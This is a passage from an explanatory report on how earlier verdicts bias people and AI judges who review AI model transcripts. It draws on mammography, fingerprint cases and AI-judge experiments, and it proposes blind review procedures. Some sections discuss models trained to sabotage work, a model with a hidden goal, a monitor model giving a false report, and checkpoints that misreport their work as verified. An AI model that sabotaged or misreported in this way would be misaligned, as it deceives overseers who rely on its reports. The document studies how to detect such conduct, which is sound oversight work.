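AI companies could measure a baseline like this for their own reviewers. If reviewers change one verdict in ten when nobody tells them anything new, and one in eight when they are shown an earlier verdict, then showing it has had very little effect. Ulery and colleagues' exact figures wouldn't apply, because reading a transcript for dishonesty is a different task, and reviewers may be less consistent at it.

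### Second readers of mammograms

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides (arbitration). At some centres the second reader can see the first one's decision, and at others the computer hides it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Breast Cancer Screening Reading*, compared the two arrangements using the records of 1.1 million women.

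When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her in 74.7% of cases if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader hadn't recalled her, the second reader did so in 2.3% of cases either way. Seeing the first decision therefore made a difference only when it was a recall. One possible reason is that a recall suggests there is something to find, whereas readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so the second reader learns little from seeing another clearance.

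This extra agreement can let mistakes skip arbitration. If the second reader copies a mistaken recall, nobody looks at the case a third time before the woman returns for tests. An AI company that sends only disagreements to a senior reviewer would have the same weakness.

The Dutch programme had a different rule when Klompenhouwer and others studied it. It recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. The table compares the English and Dutch figures, as Cooper and colleagues report them.

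| | England, first verdict hidden | England, first verdict visible | Netherlands, first verdict hidden | Netherlands, first verdict visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Recalled without having cancer | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of cancers caught | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

When the second reader of a mammogram could not see the first reader's verdict, fewer women were recalled in England but more in the Netherlands. This is probably because readers disagree more often when they judge independently. In England a disagreement gets a third opinion, which may clear the woman, but in the Netherlands it led straight to a recall. The same bias can therefore make a review system harsher or more lenient, depending on how it handles disagreements.

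In the Dutch data, readers who knew the first verdict missed more cancers but sent fewer healthy women for tests. Ultrasound-guided biopsies with harmless results fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per 1,000 women screened. For a company, the equivalent benefit would be fewer investigations of models that had done nothing wrong.

In England, showing second readers the first reader's decision did little measurable harm. Of the women recalled, 20.6% had cancer when the second reader could see that decision, compared with 22.1% when they couldn't, and there was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The small difference in recalls may have other causes, because centres weren't randomly assigned to the two arrangements. First readers also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden from the second reader (5.09% against 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to see. They may have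 behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres may have differed in their staff or patients. Six centres that used both arrangements had similar results overall, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

A second Dutch study, *Impact of the Second Reader on Screening Outcome at Blinded Double Reading* (2018), shows roughly what an independent second reader adds. The first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers who couldn't see those decisions recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. A second reader who always copied the first would have missed those 82 cancers but spared the other 530 women an unnecessary recall.

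Second readers of mammograms don't always follow the first reader, and how much they defer seems to depend on which of the two has more experience. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and Clinical Impacts of Reader Bias in Breast Cancer Screening*, studied 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first decision. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The records don't show whether a second reader looked at the first decision, so some of the pattern may have a cause other than deference.

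Deferring to a more experienced colleague may be sensible, and it saves work. A pair of readers with high agreement (0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair at 0.4. de Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the rate of cancers found, and suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing the first reader's decision. But the 81 pairs found only 712 cancers, or about nine per pair, so the study could easily have missed a harmful effect.

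New reviewers of AI models might also learn from seeing an experienced colleague's verdicts. That would be a good use of their first few weeks, as long as the company doesn't count their agreement with those verdicts as a second opinion.

### Audits of AI models

At least one person at Anthropic appears to audit successive models. In *Pre-deployment Auditing Can Catch an Overt Saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Sam Bowman played much the same role as in the company's pre-release audits. They cite such audits for Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This doesn't establish that Bowman read transcripts from all of these audits, or that he judged successive checkpoints of any one model.

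In a blind experiment, the researchers trained three versions of Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested all five with the settings of a real audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and summaries. Bowman had two hours to work out which versions were trained to sabotage, and he classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by guessing.

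The automated auditor's summaries were in effect an earlier verdict, and for two of the three saboteurs they contained no warning. Bowman still caught both by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, but he knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. An auditor preparing a normal release has less reason to expect a saboteur and may be more willing to accept a reassuring summary.

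Bowman's knowledge of earlier models could also have misled him. Even the harmless versions behaved worse than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released, so an auditor who used that model as a standard might have suspected all five. Bowman found one transcript in which a harmless version gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. He couldn't find other clear examples of sabotage, and put the chance that this version was a saboteur below 50%. Reviewers should treat an early bad impression in the same way, although this is only one auditor's judgement of one model.

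The blinding hid which models the researchers had trained to misbehave, information that nobody has in a real audit. A real audit could hide other things from reviewers, such as which checkpoint a transcript came from or what an earlier auditor had concluded, but the experiment didn't test either. It also doesn't show how often AI companies blind their reviewers or ask someone new to repeat a review.

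Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI auditing agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The agent investigated a model with a hidden goal by talking to it, searching data and examining its internal workings. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. When the developers ran many agents in parallel and combined the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

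Fixation may not have caused most of the failures, because extra attempts help for any reason that varies from one attempt to the next. If four independent agents each have a 13% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

So the improvement is about what four attempts would produce by chance, if the system could always recognise the right answer among them. A direct test would be to give some agents a wrong hypothesis at the start, give others none, and compare their success rates. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, which would suit this test because the right answers are known.

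Outside reviewers have no earlier verdict of their own to defend. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's leading public models, and Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. But each company knew whose models it was testing, and because the models were public, staff could have used them or read about them beforehand.

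### Finding the cause afterwards

The Spanish police exposed the FBI's mistake by finding the print's real owner. If they hadn't, it would have been Mayfield's denial against the agreement of four experts. When an earlier verdict misleads a reviewer and nobody notices, the case goes unreported, as do most cases in which the verdict helps. Known failures therefore can't show how often carry-over bias occurs.

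They can also suggest the wrong cause. Ken Smith, a member of the FBI's panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which had started with a computer search. That count doesn't show that searches cause errors. If nearly all identifications in those years had started with a search, nearly all the false ones would have too, even if searches were harmless. Searches are probably risky for a different reason, which is that they pick out the prints most likely to confuse an examiner.

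Knowing the outcome biases investigators too. Daoud's prints allowed the Office of the Inspector General to separate Green's real points from his false ones, but they also made the differences from Mayfield's print easier to see. The Office acknowledged in its report that these differences were less obvious to examiners working under pressure. The examiners also gave their explanations after learning of the error, and there were no notes from the time to check them against.

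The change between Green's two readings is the strongest evidence of cause in the case. Examiners vary from one reading to the next, but random variation is unlikely to make five points match the same suspect's print more closely, especially when four of them became less accurate. Massey left no record of what he saw in the print, so the investigators couldn't determine how much Green's verdict had influenced him. AI companies could compare readings in this way only if their reviewers recorded a first reading before seeing a monitor's flag or a colleague's verdict.

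## Safeguards and how well they work

A company can hide earlier cases and verdicts from an overseer, or hold them back until the overseer has recorded a first judgement. It can also change who judges and in what order, or tell the overseer to ignore what they have seen. Instructions take almost no effort, but their results are the least predictable. Hiding the history is more reliable, but the overseer also loses any useful information in it.

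### Hiding the history

For an AI judge, hiding the history means opening a new conversation for each transcript and leaving earlier scores out of the prompt. This removes the influence of earlier cases and verdicts altogether, because the judge never receives them, but it doesn't remove errors that judges share for other reasons. Temkit recommends new conversations wherever a single changed verdict would have serious consequences, and Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving out irrelevant scores where the workflow allows it.

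Judging each item in a fresh conversation increases the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) by a larger proportion when the items are short. Suppose the judge's instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transcript takes up 10,000. Judging 20 transcripts in one prompt uses 201,000 input tokens, while 20 fresh conversations use 220,000, only 9% more. With 20 forum comments of 100 tokens each, the total would rise from 3,000 to 22,000.

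Telling a judge to disregard something it has already read is a poor substitute for withholding it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers when it knew the person's race and gender with its answers when it didn't. The table gives the average gap in log-odds, where a gap of one means the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

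| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Judge only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave when it really didn't know. But the instructions also partly reduced one group's average advantage over another, so a company that checked only averages would have concluded that the instructions helped.

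The safeguard that worked was a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the details to be ignored. When Christian and Mazor showed each model its copy's answer, the model mostly followed it and came closer to the judgement it made without those details than any instruction had brought it. But the models were bad at setting this up themselves. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A company should therefore redact these details itself.

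It should also record the copy's verdict as the official one. In a second experiment, the models took sides in disputes between the user and someone else. When a copy that didn't know which side was the user's favoured the user, GPT-4.1 followed it in 83% of cases, compared with 76% when the copy didn't favour the user. Both models are fairly old, and the information they had to ignore was something other than an earlier verdict. Even so, a judge that has seen an earlier verdict could be just as selective about when it follows its copy.

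### Blind second reviews

Human reviewers can't start afresh, so the nearest equivalent is a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that firearms examiners should stop checking conclusions they already know, because such checks tend to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result. They add that more research is needed on how well blind checks work.

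Blind reviewers disagree more often. The field study *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the second was blind. For example, if examiners disagreed in 5% of ordinary reviews, they would disagree in about 21% of blind ones.

Houston's forensic laboratory introduced blind second reviews for firearms cases in November 2015. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, managers select one case a month. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that eight of the first 40 reviews led to different conclusions. The examiners resolved all eight by discussion, without a third opinion. One examiner may still defer to the other during discussion, so a company that copies this arrangement should keep both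 original verdicts on file.

Neither source shows which examiner was right when two disagreed, but estimates by Ulery and colleagues imply that a blind second examiner would contradict most false exclusions.

The extra work of blind second readings looks manageable for AI companies. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so a second reading of each would add about 50 readings, plus about ten discussions if reviewers disagreed as often as the Houston examiners did. The second reviewer must also be unable to guess the first verdict. If the company sent only transcripts judged to show bad behaviour for a second reading, the reviewer could infer the verdict from the request, so the company would also have to include some that the first reviewer cleared.

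### Recording a judgement before seeing the history

Linear sequential unmasking delays potentially biasing information instead of withholding it for good. It began as a procedure for fingerprints and other comparisons. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended it to expert decisions in general. In outline, it works like this:

1. Someone other than the examiner sorts the incoming information and removes whatever is irrelevant to the task.
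2. The examiner studies the evidence itself, such as the print from the crime scene, and records what it shows before seeing a suspect's print.
3. The examiner then receives the other relevant information in a planned order, beginning with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis within limits, but has to document every change.

For example, a detective would watch the video of a crime before reading what witnesses said. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of the Mayfield case, in which Green had reinterpreted the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's. The procedure wouldn't necessarily have prevented the false match, but it would have required Green to document and explain each change.

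In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the method into a worksheet for rating each piece of information from 1 to 5. They give another examiner's decision about the same material 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, and the results of similar past cases 4 for biasing power and 3 for irrelevance. A reviewer of AI models who followed these ratings wouldn't see a colleague's verdict on the same transcript while analysing it, but could see the record of earlier checkpoints near the end. The ratings are expert judgements informed by experiments, so a company would have to adapt them to its own work.

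The evidence for the whole procedure is mostly indirect. Experiments show that the information it delays can bias examiners, but they don't show how much accuracy a laboratory gains by adopting it. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is unclear how investigators could follow the procedure at a crime scene. It should be easier to follow when reviewing transcripts, because software can control what the reviewer sees and when.

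### Proof before preference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a similar procedure for AI judges, called Proof-Before-Preference. Before giving a verdict, a judge comparing two summaries writes notes on each one's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages to support them. The notes are then final, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion. The combined scores decide the winner.

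Tapwal and colleagues had five small open-weight models judge pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words, so neither was better. They gave the models false labels for which summary came from a language model and which from older software, then revealed the true labels. Judges that had answered directly changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, depending on the model, while those that had considered a set of criteria and locked their notes changed 5% to 22%. Judges that considered the same criteria without locking their notes changed 76% to 82%, so the criteria alone didn't help.

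These results are less conclusive than they look. The published prompt shows the judge the labels while it writes its notes, so the experiment doesn't test recording a judgement before seeing them. The new labels had no bearing on quality, so ignoring them was right, but a judge that ignored a valid correction would have an equally low rate. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and didn't measure the overhead of the extra steps, which they expect to be modest.

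A recorded first judgement may also anchor later ones. This happened with Gemma in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, except when the researchers attributed the first judgement to another model. One possible remedy is to give the notes and the history to a fresh copy of the judge without telling it that the notes are its own. People may need less help, since the reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial revised their scores about as much as they should have, although the trial was too small to be sure of this.

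### Changing the reviewer or the order

Rotation replaces the reviewer with someone who doesn't remember the last checkpoint and has no verdict on it to defend. Direct tests of rotation appear to be rare, so the case for it is based on what seems to cause the bias. New reviewers lose what the previous reviewer had learned unless they read the old verdicts, but reading them all on the first day leaves them with little independence.

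Rotating reviewers also makes checkpoints harder to compare, because two people agree with each other less often than one person agrees with their own earlier verdicts, as in the fingerprint retest. If a new reviewer rates the new checkpoint as more honest, the higher rating may come from the change of reviewer rather than a change in the model. Having the old and new reviewers judge some of the same transcripts would help show how much their standards differ.

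Earlier transcripts still influence judgements of later ones when the order is random, but the influence doesn't always favour the same checkpoint. If reviewers read all of the old checkpoint's transcripts first, a change in their standards will look like a change in the model. Mixing the two sets makes that change in standards affect both checkpoints about equally.

When AI judges have to work in batches, Temkit recommends alternating items likely to pass with items likely to fail, but the test behind this advice is weak. Three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers in view. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Accurate judging would produce much the same trend, though Temkit calls it drift. The alternating order moved the average score further from the fresh-conversation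 baseline than the sorted order did (d = −0.46 versus −0.07). Alternating may spread the bias more evenly, but it doesn't make the verdicts independent.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two simple prompt safeguards on GPT-4.1: a warning to disregard earlier scores and any mention of revisions, and an instruction to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. They had the model score one summary of a text about relativity, with and without a failing earlier score in the prompt.

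| Instruction | Score without history | Score with history | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 (−0.46 to −0.40) |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 (−0.70 to −0.57) |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 (−0.48 to −0.44) |

The warning did not reduce the shift, and step-by-step analysis made it worse. The warning raised scores with history from 3.82 to 4.04, but it also raised scores without history, so a company that looked only at the scores with history would wrongly think it had helped. With the warning, it made no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, but having an earlier score still lowered the new one by nearly half a point. The warning used 6% more tokens and the step-by-step analysis 18% more.

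The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 441 compliance messages, with or without a wrong label from an earlier review. This table combines the results for messages the older model had classified correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Instruction | Correct without a label | Correct with a wrong label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 231 | 187 | 44 |
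| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label (95% interval for the change −5.0 to +4.6 points). Without the warning, the wrong label had lowered accuracy on these messages by about 8 points. The remaining loss came from messages that the older model had misclassified, which GPT-4.1 still corrected less often when it could see the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis improved overall accuracy but did not clearly protect against the label's influence.

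These tests used one judge, and the scoring test used only one text, so they don't show why the warning worked in one task and failed in the other. A company would have to test the warning on its own judges and transcripts.

### Four safeguards for judges with tools

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a note from a supposed expert contradicted its verdict. The first was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable or adversarial and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. The second was a checklist that made the judge work out the task's requirements, cite an observation for each and pass the work only if all of them had evidence. The third was a short guide based on the judge's past runs, with rules such as verifying claims before trusting them. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific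 observed failure.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Guide from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Audit of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The starting rates differ from Sonnet's overall 11% and 33% in the main experiment, possibly because these figures give each set of tasks equal weight. The warning prevented the most harm, but also more than half of the useful corrections. The checklist had the worst trade-off, since it prevented few harmful changes and more than a third of the helpful ones. The audit preserved nearly all the corrections but prevented little harm, and it can't catch work that the judge wrongly passed. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so both would probably do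 worse against an unexpected influence.

Whether the warning is worth using depends on how good the earlier reviews are. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time on its own, the earlier reviewer is right a fraction *e* of the time, and their errors are independent. The warning prevents 13 points of harmful changes and 18 points of helpful ones, so it improves accuracy only when

$$0.13 \times 0.75 \times (1-e) > 0.18 \times 0.25 \times e$$

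which means when *e* is below about 0.68. If the earlier reviewer is right 90% of the time, the judge reaches about 80% accuracy without the warning and 77% with it. A company might accept that loss if it needs a second opinion that doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but the warning isn't a free improvement.

More elaborate prompts can also increase error. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, give less biased answers when they provide several weighted estimates instead of one. In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

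### Arguing the opposite case

Telling people how to check their judgements has reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. In *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little. Their evaluations became less biased when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had favoured the other side.

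A reviewer could ask whether they would accept the same log as proof if it supported the opposite conclusion. Someone inclined to call the late-edits transcript dishonest would then write down the best case for loose wording, and someone inclined to excuse it would write down the best case for dishonesty. This takes a few minutes per transcript, so it suits borderline cases better than a whole batch. It may not improve every kind of judgement, because reading arguments for both answers made Recchia and colleagues' participants defer less to the model but also made their probability estimates less accurate.

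### What a blind reviewer misses

Some faults are visible only across many transcripts. Suppose an honest checkpoint makes an ambiguous claim of verification in 2% of its tasks, through loose wording, and a checkpoint prone to misreporting does so in 6%. One such transcript is three times as probable from the prone checkpoint. But if 100 transcripts contain six ambiguous claims, the likelihood ratio for the whole sample is

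$$\left(\frac{0.06}{0.02}\right)^6 \times \left(\frac{0.94}{0.98}\right)^{94} \approx 14.5$$

Suppose one checkpoint in ten is prone to the behaviour. A single ambiguous transcript raises the probability that a checkpoint is prone from 10% to 25%, while the whole sample raises it to 62%. Blind reviewers who each see only one transcript could therefore reasonably clear all six.

Counting ambiguous claims across transcripts can solve this problem without showing reviewers the history, as long as reviewers record those claims instead of just passing or failing each transcript. Other faults can be found only by reading several transcripts side by side. For example, a model could spread a harmful change to a program over several sessions so that each step looked harmless, or give two users incompatible accounts of the same work.

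Brown and colleagues also argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts, because seeing them sometimes helps the judge investigate better. They would prefer a judge that accepts an earlier verdict only when its own evidence confirms it. None of their four safeguards achieved this, so for now a company can get closer to it by separating the two jobs.

### A two-stage review of a new checkpoint

The first stage establishes what each transcript shows. A coordinator mixes a sample of transcripts from the new checkpoint with transcripts from the previous one and some that contain planted faults. The coordinator removes model names, monitor flags, AI summaries and earlier verdicts, then shuffles the transcripts. AI judges read each transcript in a fresh conversation. Human reviewers record what the model claimed, what the log supports, how serious any mismatch is and how confident they are. A second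 reviewer does the same for every serious case and a random selection of the others, without seeing the first reviewer's entry.

The scoring guide can include general knowledge that helps people interpret a transcript, such as how the company's models tend to use the word "verified". Every reviewer then has that knowledge, whichever checkpoint's transcripts they are reading.

In the second stage, a reviewer judges what the checkpoint is like. If the company has enough staff, this is someone who didn't write the first entries. The reviewer receives those entries, the model's track record, the monitors' flags and a description of the latest training, looks for patterns, and reads related transcripts side by side. Earlier concerns should be phrased as things to check, such as "see whether the model ran its tests after the last edit", because Brown and colleagues found that this phrasing influenced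 a judge much less than a stated conclusion did.

If the history leads someone to notice a detail that the first reviewer missed, they add a dated correction that cites the relevant line of the log and keep the original entry on file. Remembering an earlier checkpoint's misconduct isn't a reason to change an entry. The final report includes both judgements but counts each transcript once.

In the opening example, the first entry would note that the model edited its work after the last test run but still called it verified, and that this could be loose wording. In the second stage, the reviewer would use the model's earlier behaviour to decide how suspicious that is.

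The blinding won't be perfect, since an experienced reviewer may recognise a model from its style or remember a well-known incident. The first stage also takes time, so a transcript that suggests an attack in progress should go straight to someone who can stop it. Experiments give some support to the individual steps, but the combination is untested on people who review AI models. A company that adopts it should measure whether it makes a difference.

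### How a team can measure its own bias

The team needs transcripts with known answers, and it can invent some of them. Houston's laboratory mixes made-up cases into its examiners' normal work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the initial cost of supplies was high, but that the yearly cost of preparing samples was low outside toxicology. An AI company could insert false reports into otherwise real transcripts.

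The team then assigns each transcript at random to a review with the history or without it and compares the error rates. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 76% to 68%, about the size of the drop that Kapetanovic and colleagues found with wrong labels. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of transcripts in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.76 \times 0.24 + 0.68 \times 0.32)}{(0.76-0.68)^2} \approx 490$$

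or about 980 in total. With only 100 in each group, the team could reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points, so finding no significant difference would mean very little.

AI judges need fewer transcripts because they can judge each one with and without an earlier verdict, in separate conversations. Kapetanovic and colleagues detected their drop with 219 messages. Their confidence interval implies that about one message in eight changed between right and wrong, and at that rate about 150 transcripts would be enough. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a free tool that produces matched prompts with and without identifying names and compares the answers. The tool is meant to hide names that a model may recognise from its training, but a team could prepare prompts with and without an earlier verdict in the same way.

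Reviewers who read the same transcript twice would remember the first reading, so each reviewer should see half the transcripts with the history and the other half without it. Other reviewers should get the halves the other way round, so that a strict reviewer or a difficult set of transcripts doesn't distort the comparison. If the team has few reviewers, it may need more than 490 transcripts per group, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

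The earlier verdicts in the test should be wrong about as often as they are in real work. Otherwise the test can't show whether the team would be better off without the history. The team should also repeat some reviews without the history to find out how often verdicts change by chance. It should count verdicts that changed from wrong to right with the history separately from those that changed from right to wrong, because the two can cancel out and leave overall accuracy unchanged.
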